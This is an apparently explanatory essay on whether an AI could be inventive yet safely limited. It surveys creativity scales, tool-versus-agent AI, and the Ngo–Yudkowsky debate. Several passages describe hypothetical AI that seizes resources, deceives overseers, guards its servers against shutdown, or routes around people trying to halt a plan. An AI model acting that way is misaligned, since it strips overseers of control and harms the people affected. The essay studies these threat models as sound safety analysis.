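# Is there a stable middle ground between recombining known ideas and devising new plans?

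## What interpolation, recombination and planning mean

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that no AI can be both inventive and safely limited. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a new cancer treatment. By these researchers' argument, if the AI can only vary the treatments in its training data, it will return something close to what doctors already have. But if it can work out a route to a cure nobody has tried, it can use the same ability to work out a route to something terrible.

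A middle ground between the two would be a system inventive enough to produce valuable new results but unable to produce or carry out catastrophic plans. Whether such a system is possible depends a good deal on what "varying", "combining" and "planning" mean, and people on both sides use these words loosely. "Interpolation" causes the most confusion, because it has an exact mathematical meaning that hardly anyone in the debate intends.

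### How a model learns

A general-purpose model, the kind behind today's chatbots, learns from broad data and serves many fields. It consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. With text, the model usually predicts the next word, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Pre-training takes weeks or months, and no programmer writes the rules that the model ends up following.

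Post-training comes next, and it now includes a lot of reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for outcomes. For a math problem, the model writes many attempts, a program checks each final answer, and the algorithm makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

Pre-training pushes a model towards what people have written. Reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching a result by any route, so it can reinforce a route that no person has written down if the model happens on one. Researchers disagree about how often models find such routes.

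### The geometric sense of interpolation

A nurse who takes a patient's temperature at eight and at ten can estimate the temperature at nine by interpolation. Estimating it at noon is extrapolation. With two measurements per patient, each patient can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. A rubber band stretched around the outermost points encloses a region that mathematicians call the convex hull, and a new patient whose point falls inside it is a case of interpolation. The same idea applies in any number of dimensions. For example, a grey photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel.

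*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies this definition literally and argues that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. Its theorem concerns N training points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As stated there, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull tends to 1 as d grows if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions the formula gives 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion training points.

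That number is much too small because the formula describes a different event. The quantity 2^(d/2) is roughly the number of random points at which some point first falls inside the hull of all the others. One particular new point is far less likely to fall inside the hull. Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, proves that the chance is at most N/2^d. The hull of N points fits inside N balls, each with at most half the radius of the original ball, and halving the radius of a ball in d dimensions divides its volume by 2^d. In 100 dimensions that divisor is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, so the hull of 11 trillion training points would contain a new point less than once in 10¹⁷ tries.

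*Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites Pivovarov's result that the hull of N points fills most of the ball only when N reaches about d^(d/2). For 100 dimensions, that is 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, points. A cube needs fewer, about 2.14^d, or roughly 10³³ points for 100 dimensions. Both formulas describe what happens as d grows without limit, so they give only a rough size at d = 100, but no data set will come near either figure. The error in the theorem therefore doesn't undermine the paper's main claim.

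Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues ran ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, through a trained network that turns each picture into 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of those numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) objects that images only look high-dimensional, and often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues had tested an extreme case of this, in which the data lay on a single curve and one number was enough to locate every point. New points on the curve still fell outside the hull, because a curve that bends through 100 dimensions has a 100-dimensional hull. But the objection is partly right, since a new point can lie between two training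 points along the curve and still be outside the hull. In that looser sense, a model may interpolate routinely.

The hull is a poor measure of novelty. Even a new photograph of an ordinary cat counts as extrapolation, and by the strict definition no modern system only interpolates. This does not show that modern systems are inventive. People in the debate use "interpolation" to mean producing bounded variations on the training examples, using methods already learned. That definition depends on the methods a system uses, and applying it requires a way to distinguish degrees of novelty.

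### A scale of novelty

The usual starting point comes from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, whose *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) describes three ways people come up with new ideas. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity means finding out what a style or theory allows without changing its rules. Transformational creativity means changing one of the rules. For example, Friedrich von Kekulé could arrive at the structure of benzene only by dropping chemists' assumption that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms and proposing a ring instead.

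Boden thought that transformation can produce the most surprising ideas of the three types, but the types have no single order of difficulty. In 2009 she judged combination the easiest for people and the hardest for AI to model. She also saw no clear line between exploring and transforming, since any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* she advises asking how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

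Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems for testing language models, turned Boden's types into something closer to a ranking. They pair the problems a model practises on with new ones that require a harder instance of the same method, a combination of two methods, or a different method. Plain variation ranks below these, and they deliberately avoid it because changing only the numbers in a problem often leaves the path to the solution unchanged. The examples below come from their templates.

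| Step | Practice problem | New problem |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Find the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961 | Find the greatest common divisor of 3,450 and 24,380 |
| Harder instance | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular dodecagon |
| New combination | Find common divisors of whole numbers; separately, find the roots of polynomials | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
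| New method | Count the five-letter words that three c's, two a's and two t's can form | Count the n-letter words that n − 1 copies each of three letters can form |

Repeated division solves both problems in the top row, giving 329 and 230. The counting procedure for the octagon also works for the dodecagon, but there are many more cases to track. The polynomial problem requires seeing that expressions can be factorised to find a common divisor, just as numbers can. The first polynomial is (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and the second is (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the common divisor is x² + 1.

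The last row is different in kind. A natural way to solve the practice problem is to list cases, such as words with three c's and words with two. With n letters, the list gets longer as n grows, so a solver who has only ever listed cases must drop that habit and instead count all the words, then subtract those that break the rule. Each of the n places can hold any of three letters, so there are 3ⁿ words. Only three break the rule, those that use a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

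Interpolation covers the first step and partly covers the second, where the method is familiar but the calculation may be longer than any in training. The third step, compositional generalization, is solving a task by combining known skills in a way never seen in training. The fourth, transformative generalization, requires a kind of method that was absent from training.

These labels depend on what the solver has already seen. Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The subtraction trick is new only in the first sense, since many students already know it, whereas a new cancer treatment has to be new in history to be worth asking for. When a model has been trained on much of the web, outsiders can seldom check whether a method was in its training data, because developers disclose little about that data.

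Valuable work can also come from below the top of the scale. Boden observes that the vast majority of what leading artists and scientists do is exploratory, and that even Mozart, and Crick and Watson, spent most of their time exploring spaces they had opened in rare moments of transformation. A new combination of two existing drugs could save many lives without anyone devising a new kind of medicine. The dilemma's two options leave out exploratory work. Those who deny that a middle ground exists have to show that the ability to do exploratory work, or work slightly above it on the scale, brings with it the ability to plan catastrophes.

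### Planning, tools and agents

Novel planning means working out a sequence of steps towards an outcome when no learned procedure supplies it. A driver taking the usual road home follows a learned procedure, but has to plan if the bridge is down, the ferry has stopped and the phone is dead. For the hospital, a plan might be to find a protein that the tumour depends on, design a molecule that blocks it, predict how the tumour will become resistant, and prepare a second drug for when it does. Planning is independent of the scale above, because every step of a plan can be familiar while the sequence is new, and a new method in mathematics can be a single idea with hardly any steps.

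Forming a plan is also separate from acting on it. The usual distinction comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on the risks of AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a tool and an agent that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then carries out that action, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other options that scored well.

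So a tool can plan as well as an agent. The forum post *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and one to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the AI is a tool, a person reads both plans and rejects the first, but the AI has still devised it, just as an agent would.

In general terms, an agent is a system that selects actions for their effects on the world, and a tool AI is one that answers, predicts or proposes and leaves the choice of action to people. Karnofsky granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but in a passage that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, he saw no reason to expect the tool to display its results in a deliberately deceptive way. This matters because a system that chose its words for their effect on the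 reader would be an agent under this definition, even if it only printed text.

In current products, the difference between a tool and an agent often lies in software outside the model. Developers write a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and connects it to resources such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's controls. A model that answers questions in a chat window can, inside a scaffold, make purchases and write software with little supervision, so whether it is called a tool depends partly on what people have so far connected it to. The setting also affects safety. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots.

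It also leaves open half of the definition of the middle ground. A pure tool cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, but it may well be able to write one that a person could then carry out.

### What "stable" asks for

A middle ground is stable if it persists when people train the system further, build on it or expose it to competition. Whether it persists is a separate question in each of these three cases, and each calls for different evidence.

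One question is whether such a system can exist, even briefly. A single clear example would show that it can, while repeated failures would only make it look doubtful.

Another question is whether the system stays limited once somebody modifies it. Models are seldom finished when they are released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, rather than from larger models alone. A cancer model that lacks information about poisons might need only a little further training to acquire it. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, strangers can do that training, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

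The remaining question is whether people would keep the system limited if they could. If the hospital's AI proposes treatments and staff need a week to check each one, letting the AI order its own laboratory tests would save most of that week, and a rival hospital may already allow this. Under that sort of pressure, people can abandon a limit within a month even if it is technically easy to maintain. Where the law forbids tampering with the limit, even a flimsy one can last for years.

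## The case that no safe middle ground exists

People who deny that an AI could be both inventive and safely limited rely on two different arguments. The first is that whatever enables a system to invent also enables it to scheme. The second is that most plans strong enough to achieve a very hard goal are dangerous, no matter who or what devises them. Writers often conflate the two, but either could be wrong without weakening the other. A simple search program with no general intelligence could still produce a dangerous plan for curing cancer. And even if the best plans for curing cancer were all harmless, a system with general intelligence could still devise a catastrophe for someone who asked for one.

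Both arguments came up in September 2021, when Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated the difficulty of alignment in a chat channel over two days. Ngo thought that AIs could become very good at science well before they became dangerous, and Yudkowsky thought this unlikely. MIRI is the nonprofit that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, when it had a different name. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI in 2021, moderated the debate and wrote a summary of Yudkowsky's side that is clearer than the original in places.

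### One ability behind every invention

Yudkowsky compared invention and scheming to driving red cars and driving blue cars. The two tasks have so much in common that training a system to drive red cars well also teaches it to drive blue ones. His evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who were good at chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations, even though natural selection had never favored anyone for doing so.

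The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis turned this line of thought into a more explicit argument in 2023. Set out as four premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. To invent something in any field, a system has to build new abstractions and plan with them. An abstraction is a concept that stands for the combined behaviour of many parts, as "market" stands for what a mass of traders does.
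2. New abstractions follow rules of their own, which nobody can list in advance. A ball does not behave like the particles inside it. So a system needs one general ability that can handle any abstraction in any field.
3. A system either has this ability or lacks it.
4. The ability consists of finding ways to reach an outcome, so nobody can separate it from the pursuit of goals.
5. Therefore a system with the ability can also use it to deceive people and gain power, and a system without it can only vary what it has learned.

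Premise 3 is meant to rule out a system that has only part of the ability. Ruthenis supports it by analogy with Turing-completeness. A machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. A laptop qualifies, apart from its finite memory, but a basic pocket calculator doesn't, and no amount of extra speed or memory would let it play chess. Ruthenis thinks that general intelligence has a similar threshold and that people are above it.

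The ability described in premise 4 needs a goal but accepts any goal, much as a car's navigation system needs an address but accepts any address. The premise doesn't imply that a general mind has one fixed goal, or that an AI would want anything harmful. But it still matters, because a system in the middle ground has to be unable to produce catastrophic plans, and an ability that accepts any goal will accept a harmful one. Ruthenis has a separate reason to expect bad goals. Training gives a system habits, such as avoiding plans that hurt people, and a general mind could reflect on its habits and drop some of them, as a person can lose a phobia through therapy.

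Ruthenis expects that limiting a system to one field would fail for the same reason. The branches of mathematics deal with objects that behave in very different ways, and inventing a new branch means mastering abstractions nobody has seen before. By premise 2, a system that can do this can also learn to model people. Limiting a system to engineering would work even less well, since it would also have to know a lot about the physical world. Removing the parts of a model that handle deception would not help either, because a general system could build new ones.

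Ruthenis imagines an exception in which one general AI supervises another, and its only job is to delete one particular skill whenever the other AI develops it. The pair would be less general than the supervised AI alone. Ruthenis believes people are a bit like this, because they have a fully general ability but cannot use it to rewrite some parts of their own brains. A limited inventor is therefore possible in principle under this argument, but the supervisor would have to be about as capable as the inventor, and somebody would then have to make the supervisor safe.

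#### The prediction about language models

In 2023 Ruthenis judged that language models lacked the general ability, and that making them larger would not give it to them. On this view, a model contains a tree of learned procedures with blanks to fill in. When a question uses a made-up variable name such as "vulpnftj", the model puts the name into a blank in its procedure for arithmetic, which fills a blank in a broader procedure for mathematics. The tree is so large that almost any question fits somewhere, but the model cannot add a new branch. Ruthenis took the absence of scientific breakthroughs from language models as some evidence for this view.

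That evidence no longer holds, because AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Someone who accepts the argument can respond in two ways. The tree of procedures may reach much further than Ruthenis expected. If so, a system without the general ability can be extremely useful, and the "only variations" half of step 5 is much weaker. Or current models may have crossed the threshold, which would mean they can already scheme with the same general ability they use to prove theorems.

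Ruthenis foresaw that it would be hard to tell whether a model is recombining known ideas or devising new plans. If a model plays a new game well, the game may be close to some that it knows. Inventing a new field of science on request would be conclusive, but Ruthenis thought that only a system already able to defeat humanity could do it. This makes the theory hard to confirm or refute.

#### The weak early phase

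Ruthenis also allows that a general AI may start out weak. Its general ability might at first have little computing power, and most decisions might still come from older learned procedures. Modern humans similarly lived as hunter-gatherers for a very long time before they built cities. During such a phase the AI would be general but unable to overpower humanity, which is close to a middle ground.

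Ruthenis gives three reasons why people would struggle to make use of a middle phase. First, the older procedures would still produce most of the model's behaviour, so experiments would mainly teach researchers about those. Second, the phase might last only a few steps of a single training run, if developers discovered how to encourage general thinking in a model that already had vast knowledge and computing power. Third, researchers might not recognise the phase, because a weak general system looks much like a very good system of the older kind. To detect it, they would need much better tools for reading a model's internal workings than those of 2023.

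All three are reasons to doubt that the middle ground is stable or that anyone would notice it, but none shows that it can't exist. Yudkowsky took a similar view of the timing. He mostly expected less than five years to separate roughly human-level AI from AI that would destroy the world if somebody gave it more computing power, though he said reality might surprise him.

#### Does the ability come in degrees?

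Many readers of Ruthenis's essay rejected premise 3. Some expected that a good test of adapting to new problems would show a modest amount of this ability in the models of the time, and steadily more in later ones. People also vary widely in how well they handle new abstractions, and most need years of teaching to become physicists. Ruthenis can reply that these are differences in how much a mind uses the ability. But if such differences determine what a mind can do, they may also determine how dangerous it is.

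The analogy with Turing-completeness has its own problem, because the bar is extremely low. Computers passed it decades ago, and so do some toy systems that follow one or two simple rules but are impractical for real work. Among computers that pass it, differences in usefulness come almost entirely from speed, memory and software. If general intelligence works the same way, knowing that a system has crossed the threshold is little help in predicting whether it can cure cancer or take over a country.

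Ruthenis answered that general intelligence is a method of planning that can use any model of the world the system constructs, which is more than Turing-completeness. One reader replied that programmers had been combining planning with Turing-complete machines for years without a sudden jump in results. Ruthenis then said that planning with abstractions the system has worked out for itself is much harder and needs a special method. That may be right, but nobody has written the method down, so neither side can check whether a partial version of it would be useless.

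Another reader suggested a geometric series as a better analogy. Suppose each idea a system has leads, on average, to *r* more. Starting from one idea, the system has 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, or 1/(1 − *r*), ideas in total. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, and it has no limit when *r* reaches 1. Ruthenis could therefore be right about a sudden explosion, since even a steady rise in *r* makes the total shoot up as *r* nears 1. But a system at 0.9 is already inventive and hasn't exploded. In this analogy a middle ground exists, although a small improvement could carry a system out of it.

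Yudkowsky's version of the argument doesn't need premise 3. He claimed only that methods like today's will produce the two abilities together by default, and he repeatedly corrected people who summarized him as saying that the two are impossible to separate. He thought others disagreed because people who don't know what two skills have in common overestimate how easily the skills can be separated. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump skills together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that anyone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that every thinking creature can both see and hear. We can't infer from either bias how closely invention and scheming are connected.

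He conceded that a shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of patterns and searching very hard, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He considered science more dangerous because scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world and often have to design experiments, which is already a kind of planning. People also have to understand and judge most scientific results, whereas a program can check a proof.

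Yudkowsky also had an unusually demanding standard for a useful AI. He wanted one that could stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world, and he saw no way to do that with theorems. An AI could fall far short of that standard and still meet a hospital's needs and save millions of lives, so his doubts about a middle ground don't necessarily apply to the kind of middle ground most people would be glad to have.

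### What plans that work have in common

The argument about plans concerns the work of planning, whatever kind of system does it. During the debate, Ngo described a planner that only solves hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky granted that such a planner might be somewhat safer than one that cares about the real world. But somebody could enter the actual state of the world as the hypothetical, and the planner would produce a plan for the actual world. Yudkowsky thought much of the danger was in the planning itself, although people looked for it in an AI's motives.

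*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* illustrates this with a dialogue, in which the forum writer Raemon paraphrases a real conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, because power helps with almost anything hard. Most of those plans acquire resources in ways that people would hate, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them.

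Complicated values can make acceptable plans rare. Suppose an acceptable plan must meet twenty separate conditions, such as leaving patients free to refuse treatment. If a plan chosen without regard to these conditions has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, only about one plan in a million (2²⁰) meets them all. Reading the AI's plans and rejecting the bad ones would then be slow, and it would be risky because some bad plans would look good.

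But a language model has learned from human writing, so it doesn't pick plans at random from a list of everything possible. If a doctor asks it how to cure a cancer, most of its suggestions will resemble those of a medical researcher, who takes for granted that the patient is free to refuse. So the list matters only to the extent that the model has to search beyond familiar plans. Wentworth's argument needs a further step to show that a hard goal forces it to do that.

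#### Staying on course

In his summary of the debate, Soares supplies part of that step. Most plans for getting rich by founding a company fail because competitors and customers do things the founder didn't expect. A plan that works nearly every time, whatever happens, must include ways of noticing trouble and correcting for it. Soares compares such a plan to a laser that must keep refocusing and changing direction to hit a distant target through fog and mirrors.

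A person who tries to halt the project is one more obstacle to the plan, like the fog. A plan that is both powerful and safe would have to get past every obstacle except a person with a good reason to stop it. Soares thought developers could achieve this only if they knew what they were doing, and that ordinary training tends to make plans more effective without making that exception.

Soares has also argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a long plan in full beforehand, because the right next step depends on what has happened so far. Suppose a research project consists of twelve experiments in a row, each with ten possible results. A complete plan would need a branch for every sequence of results, which makes a trillion branches. In practice, the plan has to include an instruction to look at each result and work out what to do next, so carrying it out requires something that can reason.

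This is a good argument against treating a plan as a harmless document, but the reasoner need not be an AI acting alone. The hospital's staff could consult the AI twelve times, asking for one experiment each time and looking at the result before deciding whether to continue. Soares would say that the staff and the AI together still form a system that corrects its course, and that this system could be dangerous if the AI did the hard thinking and the staff merely approved it. How much protection the staff provide depends on how well they understand what they are approving.

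#### An invented example

Selecting plans for their chance of success can favour dangerous ones even if nobody prefers them. Suppose there are 100 plans for curing a cancer. Ninety are ordinary, with chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The other ten involve seizing resources, and their chances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.95. Someone sets a minimum chance of success and discards every plan below it. The table gives the average number of plans that remain.

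| Bar | Ordinary plans left | Seizing plans left | Seizing plans as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 6.8 | 13% |
| 0.55 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 36% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 3.2 | 100% |

When the bar is low, seizing plans are only slightly more common than they were before filtering. At a bar of 0.65, they are the only plans left. This would happen even if the search were a mindless filter.

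The result depends entirely on the two ceilings, 0.6 and 0.95, which are made up. If ordinary plans could reach 0.8, seizing plans would make up about 16% of the plans above a bar of 0.65. If both kinds could reach 0.95, that share would stay at 10% at any bar. The dispute is about whether ordinary plans for a hard goal have a lower ceiling, and an example can't settle that.

The best plans for winning at chess clearly don't involve seizing resources, since a program can beat any human just by playing good moves. Ngo objected that the dialogue doesn't show where between chess and conquering the galaxy its reasoning starts to apply. Curing cancer is somewhere in between. More laboratories and money would help, but seizing them would provoke resistance, and medical research depends on hospitals and volunteers who can refuse to cooperate. How well a plan to seize resources can work therefore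 depends on how powerful the AI is compared with everyone who might resist it. A weak AI that seized a laboratory would probably lose it and fail to find a cure. This suggests that the argument gets stronger as AI becomes more powerful, and that it gives less reason to fear the first systems able to do useful research.

### From useful to chosen

Even where seizing resources would help, an AI might not do it. Resources are an instrumental subgoal, meaning something useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) formally defines convergent instrumental goals by considering an agent that has randomly generated goals and always chooses the option it expects to serve them best. A convergent instrumental goal is something that such an agent would probably choose the options leading to. The random goals represent our ignorance of what a real agent wants. But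 developers do not choose an AI's goals at random, so what a random agent would do is at best a starting point for predicting what a real one will do.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- They would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

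The philosopher David Thorstad does not dispute the first of these claims here, but argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the third. Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Similarly, an AI would accept the end of human control in exchange for power only if it cared very little about everything else.

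Thorstad tried this on a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with that sole aim, and asked whether it would do the same. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because the point was to save lives and prevent suffering.

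That answer counts strongly against the old worry that an AI would take its instructions literally, but less against the argument about plans. A search that ranks plans only by their chance of success gives no weight to moral concerns, even if the model running the search can explain well why they matter. The answer works against the argument about plans only if the system applies its values throughout the search. Recognising one monstrous plan in a chat is also far easier than avoiding thousands of less obvious harms over years of research.

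### Why large research projects need aims

Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen both worked at MIRI but wrote *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training* (2024) in their own names. They argue that an AI that could cure cancer or carry out something like the Manhattan Project would have to direct its actions towards outcomes, whatever its internal design.

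The argument starts with how people would set the task. Someone who wants a cake can give the cook a recipe to follow. Nobody has a recipe for curing cancer, so an AI given that task would have to find the steps itself. People could tell it only what success would look like, for example a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

Barnett and Gillen give a mathematical definition of a goal that concerns only outcomes. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one fact tells you about another:

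I(actions; goal achieved | future state) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number. The formula means that once you know the future state, learning which actions led to it tells you almost nothing more about whether the AI achieved its goal. For example, if all the tumours are gone, the AI has achieved the goal "no tumours", however it got there. With a rule such as "always act kindly", you can instead judge whether the AI obeyed it from its actions at the time, and the later outcome adds very little.

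A long project also runs into obstacles that its planners did not foresee, and many are unlike anything in the AI's training. An AI could in theory store a ready-made answer to each one, but there are far too many, and some are of kinds that nobody has imagined. It is much more efficient to work out answers as obstacles arise, guided by the desired outcome. An AI that has got past a hundred different obstacles in this way will probably get past the next one of a similar kind. But a safety rule can be one of those obstacles. For example, an AI that may not make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make.

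Finally, the AI has to learn along the way. During the Manhattan Project, scientists invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random numbers to estimate results that are too complicated to calculate directly. No training course could have taught these methods beforehand. A person could decide what the AI learns next, but they would have to understand the problem and the AI's weaknesses, and the work would slow to human speed. If the AI tells the person what it needs to learn and the person just agrees, the AI is still directing its own education.

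Barnett and Gillen consider an AI that makes research at least 30 times faster. People would then do only about 3% of the work, which leaves them little time to check the rest. This part of the argument would be much weaker for a hospital that was happy with research at twice the usual speed, because people could still do half the work.

They describe goal-directedness as a matter of degree, which conflicts with Ruthenis's third premise, and say that an AI can pursue an outcome and still respect constraints. They consider a safe and powerful AI unlikely, rather than impossible, with current training methods, which shape what a system does but don't determine why it does it. They also accept that AIs can be safe and economically useful for easier tasks, such as writing relatively simple code. But they believe nobody can get, by default, an AI that stays that safe while dramatically speeding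 up science.

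## The case that useful invention comes before dangerous ability

Barnett and Gillen accept that AIs can be safe at easier tasks, so part of the disagreement is about how hard a task an AI can do before it becomes dangerous. Richard Ngo agrees that a powerful enough AI would be dangerous whatever people asked it to do, but he thinks AIs may be able to do a great deal of science before they become that powerful.

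### Nine tasks

In January 2022 Ngo commented on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, the dialogue in which Wentworth argues that most plans likely to cure cancer involve seizing resources. The dialogue doesn't rely on any facts about cancer, so Ngo substituted other tasks and asked whether the argument still worked. His list has nine tasks, including curing cancer.

| Task | Does the argument work? |
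|---|---|
| Beat a chess grandmaster | Clearly not |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely not |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers | Probably not |
| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the United States | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Yes, for the sake of argument |

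The reasoning has the same structure in every row, so whether it works must depend on some difference between the tasks. One possible difference is that people need a lot of agency to cure cancer, since they have to set their own aims and pursue them for years. Ngo didn't think this settled the matter. Human brains are badly suited to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why programs beat us so easily at chess. He asked why a system with less agency than a person couldn't also beat us at curing cancer.

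Of the five open tasks, taking over the United States already requires the ability people fear, and an AI that can build a ten-trillion-dollar company is probably close to having it. The remaining question is whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company, cure cancer or solve alignment before it becomes dangerous. Alignment matters most for Ngo's hopes, because an AI that solved it safely could show people how to make more powerful AIs safe.

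### The first system that can do the job

Several people replied that even chess is dangerous if the player is powerful enough. One commenter, Ruby, described an arbitrarily powerful AI that cares only about beating the grandmaster. It might gather computing power to check its moves, protect its servers from anyone who wanted to switch them off, and drug its opponent. Ngo agreed but thought this was irrelevant, because nobody needs such an AI to win at chess. He wanted to know what the *first* AI able to do each task would be like.

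His question is easier to discuss with two quantities. Strategic competence is skill at gaining and keeping influence over people and resources in the real world. Let D be the strategic competence at which catastrophe becomes possible, and let U(X) be the strategic competence that the first system able to do task X happens to have. There is a window for X if

U(X) < D

U(X) was close to zero for chess, since the programs that first beat grandmasters could only play chess. U(X) is at least D for taking over the United States, because the task is itself a catastrophe. Nobody knows either number for curing cancer.

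U(X) can be high because the task requires strategic competence, as running a company does, or because training a system to do the task well produces that competence even though the task doesn't require it. Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars is a claim about the second possibility, so Ngo can't answer it just by showing that an AI could cure cancer without outwitting anyone.

Ngo didn't expect an AI that does groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of 2022, but he hoped it would be much worse at taking over the world than at science. He drew an analogy with evolution. Humans took over the world without first solving the Riemann hypothesis because their intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI trained mainly on science might be lopsided the other way.

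Another commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that humanity may not have cared much about the Riemann hypothesis. A fair comparison would use the time people would have taken to solve it if it had been their main goal. Likewise, the order in which AI abilities arrive depends on how much effort developers put into each one, as well as how hard it is.

A comparative disadvantage is also not enough to keep a system below D. Suppose an AI is a hundred times as good as the best people at science and twice as good at strategy. Its abilities are lopsided in the way Ngo hoped for, but it could still outmanoeuvre everyone. Ngo accepted that his argument therefore stops being useful at some point, but he needs it to hold only for the first systems that can do something important enough.

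### What keeps strategic competence low

The commenter DaemonicSigil guessed that a task is safer to give an AI if it is easy and has little to do with the outside world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard, but a system can work on it without knowing that people exist. Running a company is hard and involves customers, rivals and regulators. Poetry is less isolated than it looks, because people judge it, and manipulating the critics might be easier for an AI than writing well.

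Science is somewhere in between, and some of it is more isolated than the rest. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky thought an AI that only analyses data from a particle collider that people built and ran would be more dangerous than one doing pure mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one running its own experiments. Similarly, a hospital could have an AI design a molecule that blocks a protein, which is fairly isolated work, and leave the less isolated work of recruiting trial patients to its staff. Ngo expected people to keep doing whatever AIs couldn't. This lowers U(X), because the AI has to do only part of the task.

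#### What training rewards

Ngo's other main reason is that humans evolved to survive and compete with one another, and natural selection did very little to make them good at science. Developers can train an AI for science directly, so Ngo expected an AI to reach Einstein's level in science more easily than a comparable level of skill at taking over the world.

Ngo claimed that a species with only the general intelligence of chimpanzees would be better at scientific research than people are, if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. Yudkowsky found such a species hard to picture. He thought that science takes some very deep steps along with many shallow ones, and that specialising a shallow mind doesn't supply the deep ones. He could not completely rule out a scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an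 hour, but he would have been surprised to see one.

The comparison with evolution also leaves out what today's models learn from. Much of the human writing in their training data is about politics, business and war, so they can learn about strategy without anyone intending to teach it. Ngo thought that an AI trained only to answer questions would have difficulty applying its intelligence to influencing the world, much as chimpanzees do in applying theirs to science. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, doubted this because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than chimpanzee life and science do.

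Ngo also expected AIs to lack some of the skills that a takeover requires, such as keeping track of a plan for months. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of its plan if someone ran it for a month. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle about 4,000. Such limits can therefore grow tenfold without anyone intending it.

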